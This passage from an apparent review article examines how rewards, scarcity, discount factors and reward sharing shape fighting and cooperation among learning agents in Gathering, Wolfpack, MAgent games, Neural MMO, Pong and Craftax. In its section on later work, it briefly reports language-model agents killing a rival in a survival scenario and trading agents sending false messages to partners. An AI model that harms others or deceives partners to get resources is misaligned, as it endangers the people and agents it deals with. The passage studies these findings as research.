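| 80 steps | 0.063 | 0.125 | 10 steps |

With a respawn time of 20 steps, apples return as fast as two agents can pick them, so an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. Shooting becomes steadily more attractive as the respawn time increases from 20 to 40 steps. Beyond 40 steps, further scarcity makes no difference in this calculation, because the apples lost during the attack and the apples gained afterwards shrink together.

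In the real game, scarcity could still increase shooting beyond that point. An agent that has cleared the patch has nothing else to do until the next apple appears, so it loses almost nothing by firing. Because the measure counts shots rather than hits, some of the extra beam use in scarce worlds could be idle firing.

Agents fought in Gathering but seldom did in the variant of NEC-DAC without a reward for winning, probably because of two differences. Gathering has no teams, so the shooter keeps the whole benefit instead of sharing it with nine tribe members. The benefit also starts as soon as the rival is gone, and it keeps most of its value under a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The contest model likewise predicted heavy fighting at a combat-to-task ratio of zero.

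### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. Either wolf can capture the prey by touching it. If both wolves are within a set distance, called the capture radius, each gets a reward for a joint capture. Otherwise, the capturing wolf gets a smaller reward for a lone capture. The larger reward represents the advantage of guarding a carcass against scavengers together.

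Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of the joint reward to the lone reward. The average number of wolves per capture rose with both. The wolves cooperated in two ways. In one, they met first and then hunted as a pair. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited next to it until the other wolf arrived.

The effect of the reward ratio is clearer than that of the radius. A larger radius may raise the number of wolves per capture even if the wolves behave as before, because wolves that happen to be nearby then count as participants.

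The reward per step gives a rough idea of how large the ratio must be. If a lone hunt takes 40 steps and a joint hunt takes 60, joint hunting earns a wolf more per step once the joint reward exceeds 1.5 times the lone reward, assuming the partner cooperates. A wolf that waits beside the prey for a partner that isn't coming only loses time, so the ratio that makes waiting worthwhile depends on what the other wolf has learned.

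### From learned behaviour to a payoff matrix

Both games resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists usually describe such situations with four payoffs:

- R (reward) is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect.
- T (temptation) is what a defector gets against a cooperator.
- S (sucker) is what that cooperator gets.

A game of this kind is a social dilemma if it satisfies four conditions:

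1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed is a reason to defect against a player who cooperates, and fear is a reason to defect against a player who defects. The fourth condition therefore allows three kinds of dilemma, for which Leibo and colleagues give these examples:

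| Game | Greed | Fear | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Yes | No | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | No | Yes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Chicken ranks the four payoffs in the same order as Hawk-Dove does when the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. Researchers still use these conditions. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies them to each agent separately, so the agents can have unequal payoffs.

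Gathering has no "cooperate" action. An agent is peaceful or aggressive over hundreds of steps, so the labels "cooperating" and "defecting" have to apply to whole policies. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a game played over time, together with separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies. The returns of these policies must satisfy the four conditions from at least one starting state.

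To find out whether Gathering qualifies, the researchers first sorted policies by where the agents had trained. Policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removal times served as cooperators, and those from worlds with scarce apples and long removal times served as defectors. The researchers then sampled pairs of policies to play an episode together, using either two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. They repeated this until the averages settled, which gave them estimates of R, P, S and T, the entries of an empirical payoff matrix. They did this for every combination of respawn time and removal time. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from worlds with a large radius and a large joint reward, and the defectors from worlds where both were small.

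Some settings of Gathering were not social dilemmas, and most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear encourage aggression. Greed is a motive because an aggressive agent can remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear is a motive because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the settings.

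The matrix gives the scores of two kinds of policy at a given setting, but agents trained at that setting might learn neither. A policy learned where apples are scarce may also do badly where they are plentiful for reasons unrelated to aggression, such as moving poorly between apples. The method also leaves out policies between the two extremes. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation is usually a matter of degree, so any division into cooperators and defectors requires choosing a threshold.

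### Discount factor, memory and network size

A third experiment kept the rewards the same and changed the learning agents. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games, firing more in Gathering and hunting alone more often in Wolfpack.

For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the cause is the delay between an attack and its benefit. The earlier calculation can be extended to show the size of this effect. Take a world in which apples are scarce enough that removing the rival doubles an agent's income. The attack costs 10 steps of income now and yields the same amount per step later, for as long as the rival is away. With a discount factor γ and a removal time of N steps, it pays if

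γ¹⁰ × (2 − γᴺ) > 1

A removal time of 12 steps is enough with γ = 0.99, and 22 steps is enough with γ = 0.95. With γ = 0.90, no removal time is long enough, because the first 10 steps outweigh everything that follows. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack, because attacking would have gained them nothing, immediately or later.

The result for Wolfpack is harder to explain. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, so one would expect a higher discount factor to make wolves cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering.

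Other games show the opposite effect of the discount factor. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied learning agents in a repeated donation game, where a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3, and both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". Cooperation earns each of them 2 points per round, or 2/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting earns 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is better if

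2/(1 − γ) > 3, so γ > 1/3

The general condition is γ > c/b. A more forgiving rule, which returns to cooperation after both players have defected, needs γ > c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in this example. Geng and colleagues found that agents learned the forgiving rule more reliably, because the unforgiving one breaks down easily when players sometimes act at random.

The two results are compatible because defecting in the donation game brings an immediate gain and later retaliation, while attacking in Gathering brings an immediate loss and a later gain. Retaliation is also harder in Gathering, because an agent chooses its action from what it currently sees and has no record of who shot whom 50 steps ago. Geng and colleagues' agents, by contrast, observed the previous round.

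Experimenters can easily mistake a threshold of this kind for a property of the learning method. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which the threshold is a discount factor of 1/2. If agents in that example defect at 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6, the experimenter has only measured the threshold, whatever algorithm the agents used.

Leibo and colleagues also changed how much past experience each agent stored and learned from. A larger store reduced defection in both games. They suggest that in Gathering, extra experience with the other player helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it, and that in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

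Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, that is attacking, because an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival but has to track and line up with a moving target to shoot it. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because a wolf has to take account of its partner as well as follow the prey.

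This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared only two network sizes and did not measure difficulty separately. One test would be to make the beam aim automatically. If aiming is the hard part for small networks, this change should shrink the gap in aggression between small and large networks.

Both games can yield the payoff matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model based on the matrix alone would treat them as the same situation. It could not predict that the same change to the agents would make one group more violent and the other more cooperative, because the matrix leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn. Peaceful agents in a simulation like Gathering are therefore weak evidence that its rewards favour peace, because their networks may be too small, or their training too short, for them to have learned to aim.

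### Scarcity and aggression in later work

Recent work gives more support to the finding that agents will attack without being rewarded for it than to the finding that scarcity makes them attack more. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most striking example of unrewarded aggression. Its agents had no reward function. They collected water, energy and biomass to stay alive, and an agent with enough of these could produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its neural network. An agent could also kill others directly in front of it and eat the resources they had been carrying.

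Populations with vision evolved to attack rarely but accurately, making about three kills for every four attacks. When the experimenters halved the damage of an attack, so that a single blow no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became much rarer and the population grew. Agents in Gathering also attacked less when an attack achieved less, in their case by removing the target for a shorter time. But Bejjani and colleagues varied the supply of resources only in worlds where agents could not attack, so their results extend the finding on unrewarded aggression but do not test the finding on scarcity.

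Aggression can also change how scarce a resource is. In Gathering, an apple grows back on a timer whatever the players do. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) uses a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too many ruins its own supply. Players can again fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps without directly changing anyone's points. When the experimenters took the beam away, agents used up the apples considerably earlier in the episode. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game called Harvest, agents preserve the apples by keeping competitors out of play rather than by restraining themselves. Shooting in such games may reduce the shortage that made it worthwhile, and banning it could leave everyone with less.

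Several recent studies of scarcity use agents that run on large language models. Their habits come from their training text, and they do not learn to attack from rewards in the game, so these studies are analogous to Gathering but do not replicate it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two such agents side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. An agent could share energy or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17% of trials, with food just as scarce. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. Because none of these trials included food, they also can't show how aggression changes as food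 becomes scarcer.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, divided 25 language-model agents in a virtual town into two groups. Agents were more hostile towards the other group when they kept receiving statements that it threatened their safety and resources. The experimenters did not vary the actual supply of resources, so the increase was an effect of belief.

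Making resources scarce for language-model agents has had mixed results. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earned energy by doing jobs. When the number of jobs was halved from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models became inactive sooner on average, but the smaller ones stayed active throughout, and two agents became more efficient in the cooperative setting. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a false statement to a trading partner. When other language models judged the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer clearly different from no effect. Neither simulation measured physical attacks.

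Scarcity can also do harm when agents have no way to attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. Populations that were more diverse and could adapt overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more. This resembles the result in Gathering, where larger networks made agents more aggressive unless apples were plentiful. But the comparison favoured the simplest population, because Johnson set its agents to try the resource at exactly the rate it could sustain. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a spatial model in which agents that learned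 to seek out resources ended up worse off than agents that moved at random, because of crowding, not conflict.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) is the closest recent work to the original experiment. It used Gathering itself, with ten agents and about 120 apple sites. A language model wrote a program for playing the game, all ten agents ran it, and the model then revised it three times based on the results. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent, while in the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise reward.

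In the example programs that Gallego published, the model given only the reward as feedback wrote a program that divided the map into strips but also included rules for chasing and shooting wounded opponents. The model that was also given the social measures wrote one that assigned each apple to the nearest agent and never fired. The apple reward, respawn time and removal time were the same in both cases, so the difference in aggression came from the feedback. The description of the peace measure, which defined a higher score as less aggression, may have contributed.

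Shooting brought little advantage in this set-up because every agent ran the same program and the model's task was to raise their average reward. An attack that helped one agent at another's expense did not raise that average. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) likewise attributes the cooperation in its Gathering experiments to optimising for the whole group, and says it might not survive if each agent pursued its own reward. Gallego also kept the respawn time at 25 steps throughout. None of these newer experiments varied the supply of resources among agents that learned from their own rewards and could attack each other, so they do not test the 2017 result on scarcity.

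## Teams that can mine, forage or kill

In Gathering, agents earned no points for hitting each other. Many other simulations have explicit rewards for killing, dying and collecting resources, so an experimenter can change one reward and see whether agents fight less.

### Mining asteroids or fighting rivals

Erickson (2026) trained teams of agents for an honours project at Seattle Pacific University, *Shaping Emergent Competitive and Cooperative Behaviors in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*. In a bounded two-dimensional world, the agents could fight other agents or mine asteroids for resources. They trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, in Unity's ML-Agents Toolkit, which is software for training agents inside a game engine. The game was general-sum, meaning that one team's gain did not have to be another's loss.

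Agents fought less, and more of them survived to the end of an episode, when Erickson raised either the penalty for dying or the reward for asteroids. He could not stop the fighting completely, which he attributes to agents seeking short-term rewards. The project's abstract gives no reward values, number of training runs or fighting rates, so it supports the direction of both effects but not their size.

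An impatient agent may well prefer a quick kill to a slow trip to an asteroid. But some fighting could persist even among patient agents, because some fights are much safer than others. Suppose a kill earns K points, dying costs D, and one of the two fighters always dies. An agent that wins with probability q expects

qK − (1 − q)D

points, which is positive if q > D/(K + D). When the death penalty equals the kill reward, a fight is worthwhile at anything better than even odds. When the penalty is four times the reward, the agent needs an 80% chance of winning. An agent that catches a rival from behind and wins 95% of the time still gains until the penalty is 19 times the reward. A growing death penalty would therefore eliminate even fights first and ambushes last. This is a calculation, not a finding, but counting how one-sided the remaining fights were would help to test it against Erickson's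 explanation.

### The MAgent platform

Researchers had been building games with similar choices for years, many of them on *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a platform designed for grid worlds with up to a million agents. In one of its demonstrations, agents could eat food for reward or kill others to keep the food for themselves. They learned to rush to the food first, but when two came close, each tried to kill the other. Zheng and colleagues describe this behaviour but give no counts.

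The Farama Foundation's *Gather* is a newer version of this game, with 495 agents and these default rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a piece of food | 5 |
| Each attack on food | 0.5 |
| Each attack of any kind | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

Agents must attack a piece of food five times to eat it. If the attack penalty applies to each attack, eating it yields 5 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 7 points before the step penalty. Killing a rival takes one attack and carries a 0.1-point penalty, with no reward except less competition for food. The Farama Foundation expects agents to leave each other alone until food is scarce, and then perhaps to kill each other to keep the food for themselves, but it gives no measurements to support this prediction.

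### Crowding in Survivor

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested populations of two sizes in a MAgent game called Survivor. Each episode lasted 200 steps and began with 160 pieces of food in the middle of the map. An agent gained 5 points for each piece of food it ate and 1 point for attacking as part of a group. It lost 0.1 points for attacking alone, 1 point for dying and 0.01 points for every step.

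| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 230 | 630 |
| Pieces of food per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Share that died | 1% | 22% |

In the smaller population (given as 225 in some places in the paper), Khan and colleagues saw agents gather food and leave each other alone. In the larger one, agents near the food rushed to it, while those further away formed groups and attacked others. All agents used the same policy, so the two behaviours came from differences in what the agents observed, such as whether food was nearby. The agents ate all the food in both populations.

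A larger population has more encounters, so deaths could rise even if agents behaved as before. Increasing the population from 230 to 630 agents multiplies the number of possible pairs by 7.5 and the number of possible groups of three, such as two attackers and a victim, by about 21. But deaths rose about 47-fold, from 3 to 140. If the maps were the same size and all deaths came from attacks, agents probably became more likely to kill in a given encounter.

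The rewards help to explain why. An equal share of the food is worth 3.5 points in the smaller population but only 1.3 in the larger one, so a group attack worth 1 point becomes a serious alternative to gathering there. This fits the earlier crowding model, in which the income from gathering falls as more agents gather.

The 1-point penalty for dying is also small compared with the step penalty, through which an agent that finds no food loses 2 points over a full episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that can't expect to earn anything and has more than 100 steps left would lose less by dying at once. Sharing all reward would not remove the incentive to kill either. When two agents kill a third, they gain 2 points between them and the victim loses 1, so the population's total rises unless the victim would have earned more by living.

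The experiment can't separate the effects of crowding and scarcity, because the amount of food stayed the same while the population grew. A third condition with 630 agents and about 440 pieces of food would have kept the food per agent constant. It is also unclear how peaceful the smaller population was. Khan and colleagues report an average reward of 946 for it, although the food could supply only 800 points in total, before the step penalty. The rest may have come from group attacks that didn't kill, which wouldn't show up in a count of survivors, or from a reward they didn't list.

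Crowded agents can also respond to competition by spreading out. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained populations of up to 4, 32 and 256 agents in a world with limited food and no combat. Agents from small populations foraged close to where they started, while those from large populations learned to spread out over the whole map. Crowding gave them a reason to get away from competitors, and without combat they could only do so by moving.

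### When a kill earns as much as a meal

The rewards in Survivor favour food over killing by five to one. Food and kills earn nearly equal rewards in Battle-Gathering, a MAgent game in which four teams compete for food and fight each other. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) gave agents 80 points for food and 80, 90 or 100 for a kill, depending on the victim's team. Team A earned most for killing members of team D, team B for killing members of team A, and so on in a circle. The researchers wanted the teams to behave differently so they could test an algorithm that tracks each team separately instead of averaging over all opponents.

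The combat-to-task ratio is therefore between 1 and 1.25. Each hit on a rival earns another 0.2 to 0.4 points, and a kill takes about five hits, so killing a member of the favoured team is worth about 102 points in total. Food also takes repeated hits, at 0.5 points each, but it doesn't move or attack. An agent should attack whatever is close and easy to destroy, whether food or a rival.

An agent loses only 1 point when it dies, compared with the 80 it gains by winning a fight. Counting only these points, it would gain on average from any fight it had more than a 1 in 81 chance of winning. But a dead agent also misses all later meals and kills, which is a larger loss. This loss shrinks towards the end of an episode, when there is less left to earn, so agents that can tell how much time is left have more reason to take risks then.

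Subramanian and colleagues compared algorithms by total reward and by win rate, where the team with the most survivors wins. The experiment is good evidence about which algorithm scored best, but neither measure shows what mix of fighting and gathering these rewards produce. A score of 800 could come from ten meals or from ten kills, since both can earn 80 points.

### Three ways to reduce fighting

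A designer who wants less fighting can penalise dying, penalise attacking or increase the reward for gathering resources. Erickson tried the first and third, but none of these studies compared all three in the same game, so the comparison has to start from a calculation.

Suppose a kill earns 10 points, a fight takes 20 steps and five attacks, and gathering earns 1 point every 5 steps. The table below shows the expected points from fighting minus those from gathering over those 20 steps, at different chances of winning. Each of the three changes is sized to lower this difference by 5 points at even odds.

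| Change | 50% chance | 75% chance | 95% chance | 95% chance, no resources left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Death penalty of 10 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Penalty of 1 per attack | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Resource reward of 2.25 instead of 1 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The death penalty, the attack penalty and the higher resource reward each stop fights between evenly matched fighters. The death penalty does little to discourage strong fighters, because they seldom die. The attack penalty reduces the reward for fighting by the same amount for weak and strong fighters. The higher resource reward increases what both give up by fighting, again equally, but only while resources remain.

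A higher resource reward gives agents more reason to gather and to stay alive, since a dead agent can't gather. But it also makes resources more valuable to control. A larger prize led to more fighting in Hawk-Dove, while doubling the value of all goods changed nothing in the model of production and conflict. A higher resource reward should therefore reduce fighting when agents can gather without displacing each other, and may increase it when one agent can keep the others away. Erickson's agents fought less when the reward was higher, so in the asteroid world the incentive to gather and survive was probably stronger than the incentive to control resources.

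**Penalising attacks.** An attack penalty also applies to attacks that aren't aimed at rivals. The Farama Foundation says the penalty in MAgent is meant to discourage attacks on empty cells. In *Gather*, it can even encourage fighting, because a meal takes five attacks and a kill takes one. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 would cut the net reward for a meal from 7 points to 2.5, while the net reward for a kill would fall by only 0.9 points. At a penalty of 1.5, a meal would earn nothing.

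In Battle, the platform's team game, the Farama Foundation's default settings give agents 0.2 points for attacking an opponent and deduct 0.1 for every attack. Counting only these two rewards, agents gain points if more than half of their attacks hit. With such a penalty, agents learn to aim before they learn to stop attacking. Survivor penalises only agents that attack alone, so they have a reason to find partners and attack together.

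**Penalising death.** A penalty for dying makes an agent more careful, which can lead it to try to kill a dangerous rival first. Suppose kills earn nothing and dying carries a penalty of D. An agent that strikes first has a 30% chance of dying, and one that waits has a 70% chance of dying if its rival attacks, which happens with probability r. The average penalty is 0.3D for striking first and 0.7rD for waiting, so striking first is better if r is above 3/7, or about 43%, however large D is.

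If the first strike also costs 0.5 points in attack penalties, a larger death penalty (D) makes striking first more attractive, so two penalties that both look like deterrents can work against each other. An agent should never strike first when D = 1, but when D = 10 it should do so if its rival is more than 50% likely to attack.

In Neural MMO, agents lost 1 point for dying and received no other reward, yet they learned to forage first and then to fight. On the smaller maps, they averaged one kill each and survived for 52 steps, compared with 132 steps in a version without attacks. Suarez and colleagues attribute the progression to competitive pressure. Raising the penalty to 10 points wouldn't change the best policy, because it would only rescale the reward. When the agents played in teams of four with shared rewards, however, Suarez and colleagues had to add a reward for attacking before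 the teams learned anything significant. Williams had made a similar change to bring back fighting between tribes.

Agents can also avoid death by staying out of fights. In a MAgent battle game from *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents faced stronger enemies, and those trained with two of the methods learned to gather in a corner early in training. With one of these methods, agents ended with 7 kills and 27 deaths, because they mostly ran away or huddled together. Agents trained with the best method had 220 kills and 97 deaths against equally aggressive enemies.

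Caution can also weaken cooperation. *UneVEn* (2020) used StarCraft II combat tasks in which agents lose points when they are hurt or killed. Doubling this penalty from 0.5 to 1, so that allied and enemy lives count equally, makes the task more prone to relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid a joint action because it goes badly while their partners still act at random, as in the Stag Hunt. A designer could mistake the resulting drop in attacks for peace between the teams, when the agents are holding back because they cannot rely on their teammates.

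A penalty for the victim does even less to deter an attacker that is rewarded only for its own points. In the MAgent game Jungle, with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food, eating earns 1 point, attacking another agent earns 2, and the victim loses 4, according to *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Each attack lowers the population's total by 2 points but earns the attacker twice as much as a meal. Under the same rewards, how often agents attacked depended heavily on how they learned. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* reports an average of 7.35 attacks with independent learners and 1.14 with a method that lets agents use information from their neighbours.

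In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents that learned to share rewards with their neighbours earned 0.86 points per step. With several other methods, most agents kept away from the food to avoid attack. Agents trained with QMIX, which maximises the group's total reward, mostly stopped attacking but also mostly stopped eating. They earned 0.04 points per step, so a low number of attacks did not mean that the group did well.

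## Changing how much a rival's success counts: Pong and multi-agent Craftax

A designer can change how much one agent's gains and losses count in another's reward without changing the points for kills, deaths and resources. The most thorough test of this uses Pong, an early video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, each trying to get it past the other.

### The reward for scoring in Pong

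Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play Pong against each other. The player that let the ball past always lost 1 point. The player that scored received a reward ρ, which the researchers set to nine values from +1 down to −1. The two ends and the middle of this range look like this:

| Value of ρ | Scorer's reward | Other player's reward | Total |
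|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully competitive) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 (fully cooperative) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The value of ρ sets how much the rival's loss counts towards an agent's reward. At ρ = 1, the agent gains whatever the rival loses, as in ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At ρ = 0, the rival's loss has no effect on the agent's reward. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their interests coincide.

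Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, which saw only the screen and chose between moving up, moving down, standing still and "fire", the command that serves the ball. The pairs trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps in total. Each trained pair then played ten test games, in which 1% of actions were random. Tampuu and colleagues recorded three measures:

- **Paddle bounces** per point, which is the length of a rally.
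- **Wall bounces** per paddle bounce, which is higher when players hit the ball at a steep angle.
- **Serving time**, the number of steps before the player that has just scored puts the ball back in play.

| ρ | Paddle bounces | Wall bounces | Serving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
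| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and often played angled shots. The fully cooperative ones sometimes moved both paddles to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally between them. A paddle at the edge can only stray in one direction when it makes a random move, so it is easier to keep in place.

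*How friendly is your AI?*, the researchers' popular account on Robohub, says the transition happened "without abrupt changes". That is roughly true of wall bounces, apart from the odd value at ρ = 0.25, but not of rally length. Rallies stayed between 4 and 8 bounces for seven of the nine values of ρ, then became 66 times longer between −0.5 and −0.75. Most of the change in serving time came earlier, between 0.5 and 0. Testing only the two extremes would not have shown where either change occurred, and measuring only rally length would have shown little difference between full competition and ρ = −0.5.

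Tampuu and colleagues used smaller rewards at some values of ρ than at others, which could have affected learning. In the journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum under every scheme. They still found an abrupt rise in rally length (at 0.75 according to the text, apparently a slip for −0.75), so the size of the rewards doesn't seem to explain the jump.

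The long averages combine very different rallies. At ρ = −0.75, the standard deviation across the ten games was 535 bounces, more than the average, and in the journal version two of the ten games never reached the horizontal rally. For example, nine rallies of 6 bounces and one of 4,000 would average about 405. The average probably jumps because a pair settles into the long rally more often, while the other rallies stay short. All ten games came from the same trained pair, so the spread doesn't show whether a second pair would switch at the same value of ρ.

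### Why the switch came late

Two perfect players would do best to keep the ball in play forever whenever ρ is below zero. The journal version explains that less skilled players still have a reason to compete, because one of them will soon miss and the scorer gets the smaller penalty.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reason is. Suppose an agent can either win the point now or keep the rally going for another T steps, after which each player is equally likely to miss. Ignoring later points, winning now is better if

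−ρ < γᵀ × (1 − ρ)/2

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent should win now if the rally would otherwise end within 91 steps at ρ = −0.25, 40 steps at −0.5 and 15 steps at −0.75. At −1, it should never choose to win now. Beginners have short rallies, which gives them a reason to attack, and attacking keeps the rallies short. As in the Stag Hunt, learners can get stuck with the worse of two outcomes. Moving ρ closer to −1 reduces the skill they need to reach the better one.

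### Why the cooperative agents put off serving

After a point, play resumes only when the scorer fires. If ρ is zero or negative, the next point can't bring an agent a positive reward and may bring a negative one, so its best strategy is never to serve. Play then restarts only when a random action happens to be "fire". In the test games 1% of actions were random and one in four of those was "fire", which gives an average wait of 1/(0.01 × 0.25) = 400 steps. The serving times for ρ ≤ 0 are close to this, except at ρ = −0.75, where the time varied widely between games.

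When ρ is positive, serving is worthwhile if the agent's chance of winning the next point exceeds 1/(1 + ρ). This threshold is 50% at ρ = 1, 67% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.25. Equally skilled players have such good odds only at certain moments, such as when the rival is out of position, so they should wait longer to serve as ρ falls, and they did.

Agents can avoid playing by serving slowly, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are cooperating. At ρ = 0, agents delayed serving about as long as the fully cooperative pair but had the shortest rallies of all.

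### Shared and competitive rewards in Craftax

Pong has one ball and two players, so an agent can easily tell what went wrong. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) changed the rewards in a much larger game, a version of Craftax adapted for several agents. Craftax is a survival and crafting game similar to Minecraft. Agents gather wood, stone and food, make tools, and fight zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, such as eating a cow or making an iron pickaxe, and each earns a reward only once per episode.

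Ye and colleagues trained groups of four agents for 100 million steps under three schemes:

| Scheme | What an agent receives |
|---|---|
| Individual | 1 point for each of its own achievements, plus 0.1 times any change in its health |
| Shared | The collective reward of all the agents |
| Competitive | The individual reward, plus 1 point for attacking another agent and −0.5 for being attacked |

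Agents reached fewer achievements under both the shared and competitive schemes than under the individual one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the shared scheme probably had this effect because its reward was a noisier signal of which agent's actions had helped. Agents spent less time within sight of each other under the competitive scheme and more under the shared one.

The competitive result is hard to interpret because the scheme also let agents attack each other. An attack takes 1 unit of health from the victim and gives the attacker half a unit. If the health reward applies to these changes, the attacker gains 1.05 points and the victim loses 0.6, so two agents that hit each other once both end up 0.45 points ahead. They can repeat this, whereas an achievement counts only once. Achievements may have dropped partly because agents spent time on attacks, which don't count as achievements.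 Attacks also shorten agents' lives, which leaves them less time to earn achievements.

Ye and colleagues wondered whether distance was part of the problem, since an agent has to be near others to learn from them. But agents in this game learned little by watching. In a separate experiment, a new agent averaged 14.4 achievements when it could see trained experts and 15.4 when it could not, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents did benefit from each other's tools, and those that keep apart may find fewer crafting tables to use. When agents used a crafting table, it was their own less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four agents' tables.

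The researchers then added a bonus for staying close. Agents learned to follow each other, but as the bonus increased, they earned less from the game itself and reached fewer achievements. Ye and colleagues suggest that following others takes time away from exploring and gathering, and gains agents little if they can't learn skills by watching. Agents reached fewer achievements both when competition drove them apart and when a shared reward or a bonus brought them together, so distance alone can't explain the results.

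### Does competition produce more skilful agents?

Ye and colleagues contrast their competitive result with an earlier claim that competition drives the emergence of complex behaviour. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) made that claim in *Neural MMO*, which introduced an earlier version of the survival game in the previous section. Agents earned 1 point for every step they stayed alive. They got no points for attacking, but each point of damage moved one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker.

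Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds capped at 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put agents from different worlds together. Those from the more crowded worlds always did better. But the most crowded worlds also had eight separately trained populations, compared with one in the least crowded, so either or both differences could explain the result. On a fixed map, larger populations spread out more, as they did in the later version, and separate populations settled in different areas. On randomly generated maps, even small populations explored well. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) repeats the findings on exploration and separate areas, but they come from experiments on an earlier version of the game, not a new test.

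The Craftax result is weak evidence against this claim because Ye and colleagues increased competition by rewarding attacks, while Suarez and colleagues added agents. The studies also measured different things, and an agent can become better at surviving among rivals yet complete fewer items on a fixed list. Agents tended to spread out in both games, which counts as successful exploration in Neural MMO but may be a handicap in Craftax.

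Suarez and colleagues also made a narrower claim than the contrast suggests. They call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that it can only build on what agents can already learn from the world. A closer test would allow attacks in Craftax without rewarding them, vary the number of agents while keeping resources per agent constant, and then have agents from different groups compete in the same world.

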